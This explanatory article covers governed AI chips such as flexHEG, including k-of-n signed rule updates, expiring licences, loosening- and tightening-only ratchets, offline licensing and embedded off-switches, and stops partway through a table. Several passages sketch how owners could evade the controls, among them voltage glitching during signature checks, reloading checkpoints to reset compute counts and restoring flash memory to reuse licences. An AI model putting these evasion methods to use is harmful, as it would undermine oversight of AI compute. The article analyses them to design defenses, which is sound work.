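# Limits on policy updates for governed AI chips: ratchets, expiry, rollback protection and fallback rules

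## Governed AI chips and the power to update their rules

AI chips, or accelerators, are processors that specialize in the large matrix calculations behind AI models. Training a leading model takes many thousands of them, and few companies can design or manufacture them, so governments have come to see chips as a convenient way to regulate AI. Export controls already restrict who may buy them. More ambitious proposals would attach a component to each chip that keeps enforcing rules after the sale. For example, it could block a training run above an agreed size, whoever owned the chip and wherever it was.

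One of the most developed proposals for governed AI chips is flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEG. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) present it in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* as a way for rival states to make checkable promises to one another about AI without opening their data centers and code to foreign inspectors. The rules on a flexHEG chip could change after the chip left the factory. In some configurations, whoever had the power to change them could slow or stop every governed chip in the world.

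### The flexHEG design

The guarantee processor is a small secure computer that would sit beside or inside each AI chip, on the path between the chip and the outside world. It could read the data and instructions passing in both directions, and encrypt or sign whatever leaves the chip. Petrie and colleagues want its design to be open source so states that distrust the manufacturer can audit it.

A tamper-protected enclosure would surround both processors. If someone cut into it, sensors would trigger a wipe of all secrets on the device, including the private key that signs its reports. In a harsher version, the sensors would also blow a large number of microscopic fuses and permanently destroy the AI chip. The design keeps this self-destruct circuit separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody can trigger it remotely. However, the rules could still be used to disable the chip remotely.

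A chip's ruleset is the set of rules it currently enforces. It arrives as signed firmware (low-level code that runs on the device) or as a signed file of parameters. A typical rule would cap training compute, the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP) used to train one model. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) sketches how a cluster of chips could enforce such a cap. Each guarantee processor attaches a log to outgoing data, listing the operations that every contributing chip has performed. The receiving processor merges that log with its own, chip by chip to avoid double counting, and halts the work when the total passes the cap. A chip is in lockdown when its guarantee processor stops it from computing.

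A flexHEG chip could also be limited to attestation, without enforcing any rules. It would produce signed statements about what it had run and under which rules, and the owner could choose whether to show them to a regulator or a foreign government.

The main argument for making the rules updatable is that nobody yet knows which AI risks will materialize or which technical limits would address them. A cap that looks strict today will loosen as better algorithms get more out of the same compute. Firmware also has bugs, especially in its first versions. And if a treaty's rules can be changed by agreed updates, the parties would not have to renegotiate it from scratch each time a new problem appears.

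David "davidad" Dalrymple, one of the four authors and the originator of the idea, had wanted the ruleset to restrict future rulesets, so that no later update could do things such as force chips to report to an authority. Petrie and colleagues came to think this infeasible for early versions. Someone would have to define terms such as "backdoor" and "kill switch" precisely in a formal language, then put the code that checks for them in a bottom layer of firmware that nobody could ever correct. They also saw little guarantee that people with the power to set rules would limit their own power. The published design therefore focuses on how many parties must approve an update and treats limits on its content as possible additions.

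### Signed updates, secure boot and the k-of-n check

A digital signature uses a pair of mathematically linked keys. The signer keeps the private key secret and uses it to compute a signature for a particular file. Anyone with the matching public key can then check that the private key was used to sign exactly that file, and the check fails if even one bit has changed. In practice, the signer signs a hash of the file, a short fingerprint that no one can feasibly reproduce with a different file.

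Secure boot applies the same check each time a device starts. The first code to run is a small program fixed permanently in the hardware at the factory. It verifies the signature on the next piece of firmware before letting it run, and that piece verifies the one after it. Even owners with physical possession of the device cannot run their own firmware on it without the private key. However, Petrie and Aarne describe one physical attack in which attackers replace the firmware and then disturb the supply voltage at the exact moment of the signature check, so that the check wrongly passes. Designers can make this harder by repeating the important steps and comparing the results.

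On ordinary devices, only the manufacturer signs updates. FlexHEG would replace the manufacturer with *n* named approvers, such as states, and accept an update only if at least *k* of them had signed it.

In the three-approver example, the approvers A, B and C are major states or blocs, and the factory has loaded their public keys into every guarantee processor. Ruleset 1 caps any training run at 10²⁶ FLOP and lapses after three months. A new ruleset needs all three signatures, so *n* = 3 and *k* = 3. This is close to the basic configuration in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), the treaty volume of the flexHEG series, which also has unanimous approvers and suggests a lifetime of about three months.

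Petrie and Aarne give pseudocode for the acceptance check. In condensed form it runs:

```
accept(update, signatures, approvers, k):
    h = SHA-256(update)
    valid = empty set
    for each (name, sig) in signatures:
        if name is not in approvers:   next
        if name is already in valid:   next
        if sig matches h under approvers[name]:
            add name to valid
            if size of valid >= k:     return ACCEPT
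    return REJECT
```

The inputs are the new firmware, a list of signatures with the signers' names, the chip's stored table of approvers and their public keys, and the threshold *k*. The first line hashes the firmware with SHA-256, a standard hash function. The second creates an empty set for the names of approvers whose signatures have been verified.

The loop then checks the signatures one at a time. It ignores any signature from a name outside the table, so outsiders can't affect the result by adding signatures. It also ignores further signatures from an approver already in the set, so A can't sign three times and pass for a unanimous vote. (The code compares names, not keys, so a party whose key was in the table under two names would count twice.) For any other signature, the code looks up the approver's public key and tests the signature against the hash. If the test succeeds, the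 code adds the name to the set. The chip accepts the update once the set holds *k* names and rejects it if the signatures run out first.

This function checks who signed a ruleset but not what the ruleset contains. A ruleset that raises the cap, one that lowers it to zero and one that obliges every chip to report its location would all pass with the same three signatures. The function also doesn't check a ruleset's age, so last year's ruleset, with its three genuine signatures, would pass again today unless a separate mechanism blocked it. Petrie and Aarne point out that updates can also change the table of approvers and the value of *k*. If *k* were 2 in the three-approver example, A and B could sign an update that deleted C's key, and C would have no say in any later ruleset.

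### Voluntary and forced updates

An update that passes the check still has to get onto the chip, and the chip sits in the owner's building.

In the simplest arrangement, approvers publish a signed ruleset and owners choose whether and when to install it. Petrie and Aarne consider this sufficient where chips only attest, because each attestation identifies the ruleset it refers to. A government that wants proof of compliance with ruleset 2 will not accept a certificate issued under ruleset 1, but the chip keeps working either way, so the owner can decide whether to update to satisfy that government.

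Voluntary updates fail when everyone has to follow the new rules. Suppose the three approvers learn that training runs of 10²⁶ FLOP are more dangerous than they had thought, and sign a ruleset 2 with a cap of 10²⁵. The owners whom the lower cap would restrain have the most reason not to install it. Approvers could demand attestations and threaten retaliation, but *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* describes a problem with this whether or not the chips allow rollback, which means reinstalling an older, validly signed version. If they allow it, an owner can install ruleset 2, attest to it, and secretly go back to ruleset 1. A state whose chips prevent rollback can still wait for the others to install ruleset 2 first, and in the meantime it alone can run the larger jobs.

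A forced update is one that the owner must install for the chip to keep working normally. Updates are usually forced by a lifetime, which a clock inside the device counts down. If no new ruleset has arrived when the time runs out, the chip goes into lockdown. Petrie and Aarne achieve the same result with operating licences, which are short-lived signed permissions that can each carry a minimum version number. In the three-approver example, an owner could ignore ruleset 2 for at most three months.

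Expiry also solves a problem that defeats most ideas for a remote off-switch, which is that the owner controls which messages reach the chip and can block a command to stop. With expiry, the chip stops when the authority declines to renew a time-limited permission, so there is no message to block. Petrie and colleagues therefore regard this as the only reliable way to switch a chip off remotely. Disconnecting the machine from the internet doesn't prevent the shutdown, because the clock keeps running and the owner still needs the next signed file, brought on a memory stick if necessary, to stay in operation.

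When chips must install updates to keep working, the approvers who sign those updates can control the chips remotely and decide what they may compute. They could cut the cap to a trivial figure, and an owner who refused to install the update would be left with a dead chip. They can also stop the chips altogether by withholding signatures. Under the unanimity rule of the three-approver example, one refusal is enough. If A will not sign any successor to ruleset 1, every governed chip will lock down within three months, including those in B's and C's territory.

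The word "backdoor" poorly describes the power to update a chip's rules. Petrie and Aarne set out 25 requirements for a flexHEG system, including that the chip accept an update only with authorization from enough of the pre-specified parties, and that it contain no backdoor for secret surveillance or control. An update that shut down a whole country's data centers could meet both of these requirements, since it would be properly signed and public.

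### Evasive owners and overreaching authorities

Owners may try to get around the rules. Petrie and Aarne expect a company under domestic law to cheat only where it can hope to escape detection. It would have to limit the scheme to a few trusted employees for fear of whistleblowers, and to a few chips that could plausibly go missing because of inspections, although they also note that dozens of people took part when Volkswagen rigged its cars to pass emissions tests. A state that openly breaks a treaty doesn't need to hide, so it could put thousands of specialists to work on the chips it holds, and a single firmware flaw might let it remove the restrictions from many chips at once. Fast, compulsory updates are the natural defense because they patch the flaw before many people can use it.

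Authorities may overreach. A coalition with enough votes could write a rule that throttles a type of chip or model used mainly by one state, because of a political quarrel or to make that state share its technology. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* gives this as the reason major states would probably insist on a veto. Theft of the approvers' private keys poses a similar risk, since a thief with *k* of them could do everything the approvers can. The natural defense is to make updates slow, narrow in scope, or possible to refuse.

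These defenses conflict with each other. If the three-approver chip came with a permanent guarantee that no update could push the cap below 10²⁵ FLOP, its owners would be safe from a ruleset that shut them out of serious AI work. But if better algorithms later made a run of that size dangerous, A, B and C could not lower the cap enough to block it, even if all three agreed. And if the code behind the guarantee had a security flaw, nobody could fix it without the owners' cooperation, which Petrie and Aarne call a major downside of any irrevocable minimum.

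A single party can also pose both dangers. An approver that had secretly found a way around the mechanism on its own chips could refuse to sign further updates, and everyone else's chips would lock down while its own kept running. The treaty volume describes this scenario as particularly dangerous, and a design that guarded only against owners, or only against authorities, would probably not stop it.

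Petrie and colleagues acknowledge that a global regime of this kind would have significant potential for abuse. Their main answer is to require several major states to consent to every rule. They add that governments convinced that AI poses a nuclear-scale danger would impose some form of oversight anyway, probably a more intrusive one. To preserve the spirit of Dalrymple's original idea, however, they recommend leaving out forced updates and using the chips for verification, perhaps along with commitments that owners take on voluntarily for a fixed period. This removes the risk of an authority overreaching through forced updates, but it also removes the ability to bind an unwilling owner. Anyone who thinks that ability is necessary still needs a way to limit forced updates.

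### The position in December 2026

No AI chip on sale is publicly known to enforce a ruleset controlled by several parties. Petrie and Aarne mention an early prototype that uses power consumption measurements, and they hoped for large-scale deployment by 2027. For guarantee hardware built into the chip itself, they estimate that governed chips would displace ungoverned ones in frontier AI development 3.7 to 7.9 years after a manufacturer starts work. If a manufacturer had started at the end of 2026, this would happen in 2030 at the earliest.

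The components of a simpler scheme already exist. On chips with secure boot, the manufacturer holds the signing key. Petrie and Aarne think that modified firmware might make existing accelerators depend on periodic authorization from the manufacturer or a regulator, without new hardware. In the terms used above, such a chip has *n* = 1 and *k* = 1, and its owner is protected mostly by the freedom to decline an update.

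On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia over alleged backdoor risks in the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market. The regulator cited American experts as saying that Nvidia's technology for tracking chips and shutting them down remotely was mature. On 5 August Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber Jr., replied in a company post titled *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware.* that Nvidia's chips have no kill switches and should not have any, because hackers and hostile states could exploit them. The post denies that there is a kill switch inside the chips, but it does not address what the holder of a firmware signing key could add to them.

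Since then Nvidia has moved toward verification. It will require cloud providers outside the United States that specialize in renting out AI chips to run a tool called Fleet Intelligence (IANS, *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips*, 2026). The tool verifies the identity and location of Nvidia's products for audits by the US Commerce Department. IANS mentions no power to disable the chips.

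American legislation has so far taken the same direction. The main bill, the Chip Security Act, aims to stop the smuggling of advanced chips to China. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the central clauses of the version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026. Rehman disclaims legal expertise, but the quoted wording is clear on the main points. Within a year of enactment, the Secretary of Commerce would have to require exported chips to carry a "chip security mechanism" for reliably verifying whether someone has illegally diverted them. The mechanism could be software, firmware, hardware or something physical, and periodic on-site audits would qualify. A separate rule would require reports to the Commerce Department when a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip is where it should be, including cases with evidence of tampering.

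None of the quoted duties requires a way to change a chip's rules or switch it off. A clause on "enhanced" mechanisms leaves room for stronger requirements. The Secretary would have two years to assess these mechanisms and up to two more to make any of them mandatory on exported chips. One department of one government would make that decision, not a quorum of rival states.

The Chip Security Act was not yet law in early December 2026. Its sponsor, Representative Bill Huizenga, had proposed adding chip-security provisions to the House version of the annual defense bill, beginning with an assessment of mechanisms for detecting diversion (*Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*). The House passed its defense bill on 22 July (Ripon Advance, *LaHood’s priorities included in House-approved 2027 NDAA*, 2026). In mid-November the act was one of three chip-security bills under consideration for the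 Senate's version (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026). Rehman expected the defense bill's final text before the end of December.

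## Proposed ratchets that let rules only loosen or only tighten

One way to limit forced updates is to use a ratchet, which would let a governed chip's rules only loosen or only tighten. Approvers could keep issuing updates, but the ratchet would block any that moved the rules the other way.

### Definitions

Let P(t) be the set of workloads a chip permits at time t, and P(t+1) the set the next ruleset would permit. The symbol ⊆ means "is contained in or equal to".

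- A loosening-only ratchet requires P(t) ⊆ P(t+1). Whatever the old ruleset permitted, the new one must permit too.
- A tightening-only ratchet requires P(t+1) ⊆ P(t). Whatever the old ruleset forbade, the new one must forbid too.

Under the first condition, every later ruleset must permit everything the factory ruleset permitted, because P(0) ⊆ P(1) ⊆ P(2) and so on. Under the second, no later ruleset can permit anything the factory ruleset forbade. An update that leaves the permitted set unchanged passes both tests. An update that raises the cap on training runs but bans a risky training method fails both, because it permits something new and forbids something previously permitted.

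The effect of a ratchet depends on what counts as a workload. If P lists only computations, it stays the same when a new ruleset permits them only at a tenth of the speed, or only after the chip has reported its location, so a loosening-only ratchet would let the update through. To protect the owner, each entry in P has to include the conditions, such as "this computation, at full speed, without reporting". Whether a ratchet allows a security patch also depends on whether P means what the rules are supposed to permit or what the chip permits in practice, bugs included.

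*Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024), an early flexHEG document, warns that forced updates could become a ratchet for imposing ever more intrusive rules, and suggests a permanent fallback ruleset as a defense. In that scenario, P shrinks because the approvers keep choosing to shrink it, whereas a tightening-only ratchet would prevent them from ever expanding it.

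Any ratchet limits flexibility, which was essential in the early proposals. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* (2024), a short memo calling for work on the idea, has two critical requirements: that nobody can bypass the check, and that there is "maximum flexibility for the decision-makers" without the need for new hardware.

The evidence on ratchets for AI chips consists of design arguments rather than tests. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), which sorts proposals by feasibility, describes enforcement embedded in hardware as still largely theoretical. Design arguments can establish which updates a ratchet would block and who would bear the burden, but not that engineers could build one that would withstand attempts to bypass it.

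### Voluntary updates as a loosening-only ratchet

The simplest loosening-only ratchet is to make updates voluntary, which needs no extra code. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* points out that owners will then install only updates that benefit them by giving them new options. Owners therefore don't have to worry that a later update will make their chips report to an authority.

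This is not quite the ratchet defined above, because owners judge an update as a package. An owner who wants larger training runs might accept a ruleset that raises the cap to 10²⁷ FLOP and also makes the chip report its location. P then loses every unreported run, with the owner's consent. Approvers could tighten the rules a good deal over several updates by bundling restrictions with valuable permissions. If the chip allowed rollback, the owner could return to any earlier ruleset, and the workloads within reach would be the union P(0) ∪ P(1) ∪ … ∪ P(t), which can only grow. But the flexHEG designs generally assume that chips block rollback, so an owner who accepts a bad package cannot reverse it.

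In another respect, voluntary updates protect owners better than a ratchet built into the chip. Rulesets on a chip with a ratchet could still expire, forcing owners to install successors, although only looser ones. The approvers could then stop the chips by not signing a successor, which they could not do if updates were voluntary and rulesets never expired.

They could still apply pressure from outside. In the interim report, Petrie and colleagues suggest that up-to-date chips could be made not to work with outdated ones, for instance by not sending them frontier models to run, although they doubt that this would be enough of an incentive. An outdated chip would still permit everything it did before, but it might be worth much less to its owner.

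Approvers could also wait until existing chips are no longer useful. A ratchet limits each chip according to that chip's own earlier rules, so manufacturers could, if they cooperated, ship the next generation with stricter ones. Petrie and Aarne cite an analysis by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, which suggests that an old generation remains useful for frontier development for 2.7 to 3.9 years after a new one launches. A loosening-only ratchet would therefore delay stricter rules at the frontier by several years, but not permanently prevent them.

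### Starting from a near-total ban

Most regulators would rather start with light rules and add restrictions if the evidence justifies them. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026), for example, proposes starting flexHEG-capable chips with three minimal rules, including a duty to attest compliance at regular intervals. With a loosening-only ratchet, the chips could never have stricter rules than these.

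The treaty volume accepts that this often makes the ratchet unreasonable, but describes a scenario where it might work. In that scenario, a major incident convinces governments that advanced AI is dangerous, without making clear how dangerous. They presume that large workloads are unsafe until someone shows otherwise. The first ruleset bans everything above a moderate FLOP threshold, and each update adds exceptions for particular types of work, so the ruleset becomes a list of what is allowed.

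At the start of the rollout, almost all the world's compute would be older chips without these restrictions, and the new chips would go only to data centers that run approved models. Governments would have paused frontier research after the incident, and it would then resume gradually on the new chips. Further updates would permit more kinds of AI use and important work unrelated to AI, until the chips were permissive enough to take over almost all AI inference.

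Although the ratchet forbids new restrictions, later updates could still control how people use a powerful model. Suppose an update lets research chips train larger models, provided they send those models only to chips with certain safeguards. The update removes no abilities from the research chips, which could not train such models before, or from the receiving chips, though their owners must install the safeguards to get the new models. For this to work, the original firmware only has to let a chip prove which version it is running.

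The plan is coherent, but in its early years the chips would enforce little of the pause. Governments would have to use other means on older hardware, and *The Open-Weight Paradox* predicts that a significant fraction of global compute will stay outside any hardware regime during the transition. The exceptions are a more lasting problem, because none of them can be withdrawn. Petrie and colleagues give a related warning that irrevocably approving a model is risky, since its full potential for misuse may emerge long after release. Cautious approvers would therefore grant exceptions slowly, leaving owners with idle or underused chips.

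### New evidence, broken rules and better algorithms

After the first ruleset, a loosening-only ratchet prevents approvers from tightening the rules in response to new dangers. If they learn that runs of 10²⁵ FLOP are dangerous, they cannot lower a cap of 10²⁶ FLOP. They also cannot add new kinds of control, such as requiring a licence for work that previously needed none. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* counts this as a real limitation, although the same restriction is how the ratchet prevents abuse.

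The ratchet also blocks some repairs. A cap on training compute only works if the chips count all the compute that went into a model. Petrie and Aarne describe how an owner could cheat by training up to the cap, saving the half-finished model, and loading it again as if it were ordinary data, which resets the count to zero. One of their remedies is to hold incoming data for about three months. With a cap of 10²⁶ FLOP, a run of 10²⁷ FLOP split up this way would take at least 30 months.

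If the first ruleset shipped without this delay, the chips would in practice permit the stitched-together run. Adding the delay later would block that run and shrink P, so the ratchet would reject the patch. Voluntary updates have the same result because, as the treaty volume concedes in a footnote, nobody can force owners to fix firmware that fails to block what it should.

A designer could instead apply the ratchet only to what the rules are meant to permit. The stated cap would still be 10²⁶ FLOP, so the patch would pass. However, the delay would also hold up honest owners who import large datasets. Approvers could also present other new burdens as repairs, and the chip can't detect their motives. A lenient ratchet therefore gives approvers a way around it, while a strict one preserves loopholes. Either version allows patches that leave P unchanged, such as a fix for a flaw that leaks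 the owner's secrets.

A fixed compute threshold also weakens with time, even if it has no bugs. If better algorithms halve the compute needed for a given capability every *d* years, then after *t* years a run at a fixed cap C achieves what would take C × 2^(t/d) FLOP with today's algorithms. If *d* were one year, a cap of 10²⁵ FLOP would allow the equivalent of today's 10²⁶ FLOP run after about 3.3 years. Since approvers could never lower the cap, they would have to start with a safety margin. Setting the cap *m* times below the danger level keeps it below that level for *d* × log₂(*m*) years, so a hundredfold margin would last about 6.6 years with *d* at one year. In the meantime, the cap would ban many harmless runs.

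The treaty volume offers two replies. The first is that older, ungoverned chips will create the same problem anyway. That is fair for runs small enough to fit on those chips, but it applies less as they go out of use. The second is that better algorithms also help the developers with the most compute, who would stay ahead and could use their stronger models to build defenses. Governance would then need to cover only the frontier as it advances. This may be right for many risks, but it assumes that the leaders build those defenses in time and that defense is practical. If either assumption fails for a dangerous capability, approvers will want a lower cap, and the ratchet will stop them from imposing it.

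### Tightening-only ratchets

The flexHEG reports discuss ratchets only in the loosening direction. The mechanism they describe that is most similar to a tightening-only ratchet is what Petrie and colleagues call a binding commitment. An owner places its own chips under a rule that it cannot revoke for a fixed period, and can prove this to others. Unlike a permanent ratchet, the commitment is voluntary and temporary. Two rivals could make matching commitments and renew them well before they lapse, so that each would have warning if the other meant to stop. A chip cannot easily enforce a promise like "I will if you will", so the rivals might take turns, committing a fraction of their chips each time.

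*Resourced Authority A Mechanism-Design Model for Participatory Governance of Deployed AI Agents* (2026) describes another related mechanism, a fixed ceiling. Chips run on signed licences that each contain a compute budget β, and a layer on the accelerator keeps β at or below a maximum Γ, whatever the signers write. The signers can raise and lower budgets freely beneath the ceiling, whereas a tightening-only ratchet would make every reduction permanent.

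A tightening-only ratchet protects people who fear what the chips might be used for. In the three-approver example, A, B and C can each already veto a looser ruleset, so the ratchet would matter only if all three changed their minds or someone stole their keys. If two signatures were enough, the ratchet would help C more, because it would stop A and B from lifting the cap over C's objections.

A tightening-only ratchet gives owners no protection. The approvers could cut the cap to zero, and no later ruleset could raise it. A thief with enough keys could sign a ruleset that permits nothing and permanently disable every chip that installed it. A loosening-only ratchet would prevent this, but the same thief could sign a ruleset with no restrictions and permanently free every chip that installed it.

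A tightening-only ratchet also makes honest mistakes permanent. Petrie and Aarne expect that chips which classify workloads by indirect signs, such as power use and communication patterns, will sometimes flag harmless work. Correcting such a false alarm means permitting something the chip used to block, which the ratchet prevents. The owner would have to change the workload or buy new hardware. Approvers who understood this might hesitate to impose a restriction on uncertain evidence, even when a quick, temporary one would be sensible.

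### Three updates under each ratchet

Ruleset 1 in the three-approver example caps every training run at 10²⁶ FLOP. Suppose it also has the reloading loophole, and that A, B and C all sign three successors. Ruleset 2 lowers the cap to 10²⁵ FLOP after new evidence of danger. Ruleset 3 keeps that cap and adds the three-month delay. Ruleset 4 keeps both changes but exempts weather-forecasting models from the cap, because the approvers now have good evidence that these are harmless. The chip has a built-in ratchet that compares what each ruleset permits in practice.

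| Update | Loosening-only ratchet | Tightening-only ratchet |
|---|---|---|
| Ruleset 2: lower the cap to 10²⁵ | Rejected; the cap stays at 10²⁶ | Accepted |
| Ruleset 3: close the loophole | Rejected; the loophole stays open | Accepted |
| Ruleset 4: exempt weather models | Rejected as written; accepted if redrafted with the old cap and the loophole | Rejected; weather models stay capped at 10²⁵ |

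Without a ratchet, all three updates would take effect. With the loosening-only chip, a patient owner can evade the cap, and the approvers must repeat this known flaw in every future ruleset. The tightening-only chip closes the loophole, but weather forecasters are allowed only a tenth as much compute per run as they were at the start.

If updates were voluntary and there were no built-in ratchet, different owners would end up on different rulesets. Most would skip rulesets 2 and 3. A weather-forecasting company might well install ruleset 4 despite its lower cap, because the exemption is worth more to it than anything it gives up. An AI developer would stay on ruleset 1.

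### Rules about future rules

Ratchets belong to a wider class that the treaty volume calls rules about future rules. Most of these, such as a ban on favoring particular states, are hard to define in terms that a chip could check, which was also a problem with Dalrymple's original plan. A ratchet on a single number is much easier, since the chip only has to confirm that the new cap is no lower than the old one, or no higher. Automatically comparing two rulesets written as general-purpose code is far harder.

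A milder option is to require more signatures for bigger changes. Petrie and Aarne suggest that a modest majority could approve changes to a parameter file within a set range, while changes to the whole system would need a supermajority. In the three-approver example, any two approvers might be able to move the cap between 10²⁵ and 10²⁷ FLOP, while any other change would need all three. A and B alone could then not impose a cap of 10²⁴ on an owner. All three together could still change the range by signing a whole-system update.

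The same weakness would defeat a ratchet stored in ordinary firmware. Approvers could first sign an update that deletes the ratchet but leaves every permission as it was. This update would pass because P has not changed. They could then sign any ruleset they like, because nothing on the chip would compare it with the previous one.

Petrie and Aarne conclude that a firm commitment about future updates requires some logic that no update can modify. For a ratchet, this fixed part would have to include the code that compares a new ruleset with the current one, the record of the current ruleset, and the startup code that sends every update through the comparison. Any bug in the fixed part would be permanent, as with an unpatchable fallback ruleset, so designers have a strong reason to keep it small.

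However, approvers could get around the ratchet if its fixed part is too small. Suppose the fixed part only tests that a new cap is no lower than the old one, and updatable firmware counts the operations. Approvers could leave the cap at 10²⁶ and sign firmware that counts every operation ten times. The cap would pass the test, but owners would be limited to a tenth of their former compute. To prevent this, the designers would also have to freeze the counting code, including any loopholes in it.

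## Proposed rules and licences that expire

Expiry limits how long a chip can go without a new ruleset, whereas a ratchet limits what that ruleset may contain. Expiry is the usual way to force an update, so it mostly helps whoever signs the renewals. But it also gives owners some security, because an authority cannot easily take back a permission it has already signed and delivered.

An expiring licence works as a remote off-switch because the chip's owner can block an order to stop but cannot forge a renewal without the authority's private key. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) calls this a deadman's switch, like the control that brakes a train when the driver lets go. The method depends on safe keys, tamper-resistant hardware and a trustworthy measure of time.

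### Expiring rulesets and operating licences

An expiring ruleset applies equally to every chip. If A, B and C let ruleset 1 lapse without a successor, their own chips stop along with everyone else's, so they have a reason not to let it lapse. An operating licence can apply to a single chip, so the authority could renew licences for all but one chip in a data center, or for all but one company.

Petrie and colleagues therefore class licences as discretionary. The authority can act on facts that no chip could observe, such as a failed audit or a report of theft, but it could also act on a political grudge.

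*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* describes a case where this discretion would be useful. A state might claim to have lost some chips and secretly run them in a hidden data center. If other states could confirm that nobody had issued licences for the missing chips, the loss would matter less. Showing a licence proves that it exists, but proving that none exists is much harder. Petrie and Aarne think that would probably need hardware-backed evidence from every device that holds the signing key.

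The two methods also work together. Suppose ruleset 1 lasts 90 days, but each chip also needs a 30-day licence that specifies a minimum ruleset version. Once the authority starts issuing licences that require ruleset 2, no owner can stay on ruleset 1 for more than about 30 days.

### Offline licensing, step by step

Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, worked out a minimal licensing scheme that a manufacturer might add to existing chips through a firmware update. The scheme is called offline licensing because the chip checks each licence without a network connection.

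A licence is a small signed file with three fields: the number of clock cycles it allows, the ID of the chip it is for, and a licence ID that works as a serial number. Petrie's example allows 10¹⁵ cycles, which would last about 6.8 days on a chip running at 1.7 GHz. After secure boot, the chip does the following:

1. It looks for a licence in its non-volatile memory, which keeps data when the power is off.
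2. It checks that the device ID matches its own, that the licence ID is higher than any it has used before, and that the allowance is a sensible number. It then checks the signature against the regulator's public key, which is part of the firmware.
3. If any check fails, it refuses to compute and asks for a licence.
4. If the checks succeed, it records the licence ID as used and adds the allowed cycles to a usage meter.
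5. It runs normally while the meter counts down. At zero it halts and goes back to the first step.

The device ID prevents an owner from unlocking thousands of chips with one licence, and the rising licence ID prevents reuse. In step 4, the chip records the licence ID before it adds the cycles. Otherwise, an owner could cut the power between the two operations and use the licence again.

The record of used licences must be stored in memory that the owner cannot rewrite. With ordinary flash memory, an owner could copy the contents, use up a licence, and restore the copy. Petrie suggests using eFuses, microscopic fuses that a chip can burn but never repair, although existing chips may have only tens or hundreds to spare. If each licence burned one fuse, licences of 6.8 days would need about 270 fuses over five years, while 90-day licences would need about 20.

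This favors large licences, but in the basic design, a chip loses whatever remains of its current licence when it powers off. An owner who restarted a chip 30 days into a 90-day licence would lose the other 60 days and need a new licence.

None of the licence's three fields is a date, so an unused licence never expires. An owner could stockpile licences and keep running chips long after the regulator stopped issuing them. Petrie proposes that the regulator demand attested proof that a chip has used its earlier licences before granting more. A regulator that had already issued a year's supply would still have to wait a year for those licences to run out.

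The scheme also leaves the manufacturer with a good deal of power. Because the regulator's public key is in the firmware, whoever signs firmware could replace the regulator or remove the licence requirement.

### Embedded off-switches

Firmware licensing concentrates its security in a few places, such as the signature check at startup, and an attacker who gets past one of them may defeat the whole scheme. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* proposes scattering thousands of independent security blocks among the chip's computing circuits. Each block would do a small but essential job, such as addition or routing data, and would not work without a licence. An attacker would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the circuits around them.

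Each block would need fewer than 40,000 transistors, nearly all of them for checking signatures. Ten thousand blocks would then use at most 400 million transistors, or 0.5% of the 80 billion in an Nvidia H100.

To get a licence, each block generates a nonce, a 128-bit random number that it uses only once, and sends it to the authority through the owner. The authority signs a licence for that nonce, and the block checks the licence and adds to its allowance. The allowance starts at zero whenever the chip powers on and falls by one with each operation.

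The block doesn't have to keep a record of old licences, because they won't match a new nonce. For the same reason, owners cannot stockpile licences for nonces the block hasn't generated yet. They might still build up an allowance by leaving a chip on and idle, but they would lose it when they switched the chip off.

The authority's public key would be wired permanently into the circuit, so no update could replace the authority. This would protect owners and regulators from a corrupt manufacturer. But nobody could cancel a stolen key on chips already in use, and if the authority lost every copy of its private key, the chips would never run again. Petrie recommends storing backups in separate places, and using different keys for different batches of chips to limit the damage if one is stolen.

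Another drawback is that data has to leave the site. Petrie estimates the nonces at about 10 kB and acknowledges that sending them may worry operators of air-gapped data centers, which have no connection to outside networks. At 16 bytes per block, 10 kB covers roughly 600 blocks, so a chip with 10,000 blocks would have to send 160 kB. The nonces are random numbers, which look just like encrypted data, so a security officer could not easily confirm that nothing else was leaving with them.

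The claim that the blocks would fit on a chip is fairly well supported, because the transistor counts come from published circuits for the individual parts. Only analysis supports the claim that the blocks would resist a determined attacker.

### Progress by 2026

Licences that unlock hardware are already sold commercially. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, point to Intel On Demand, under which customers pay to activate extra functions on a processor. Intel On Demand shows that the basic transaction is practical, but its customers have much less reason to attack the mechanism than a state whose AI program depends on the hardware.

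The published designs for AI chips are still mostly unbuilt. In April 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reviewed designs including *Embedded Off-Switches* and rated on-chip metering as needing research and development. It noted a lack of working prototypes and cited an estimate of 18 months to 4 years for development, plus 4 years for wide deployment. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) adds that offline licensing does not exist on current hardware, and that it could be added later only to chips that already have certain firmware. Petrie was more optimistic in 2024, estimating three months for a proof of concept and six for a sturdier version, partly because public documents suggested that the H100 already had the most important security features.

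A newer design would slow chips instead of halting them. Ma, Forzani and colleagues (2026) tested it on a simulated Nvidia A100 in *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*. Cutting the capacity of the chip's shared cache to an eighth made the chip up to 80% slower at processing prompts but hardly affected how fast it generated output. Making the cache eight times slower to respond mostly slowed output generation instead. Performance settled within 80,000 cycles, or less than a tenth of a millisecond.

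Ma and colleagues leave the design of the trigger to others. They mention a signed signal from a trusted authority as one option, but an adversary might try to block it. A chip that ran slowly by default and needed a current licence to run at full speed would avoid this problem.

### Clocks, cycle counters and work allowances

A chip needs some way to know when a permission has run out.

| Measure | What uses it up | When the chip is off | Main weakness |
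|---|---|---|---|
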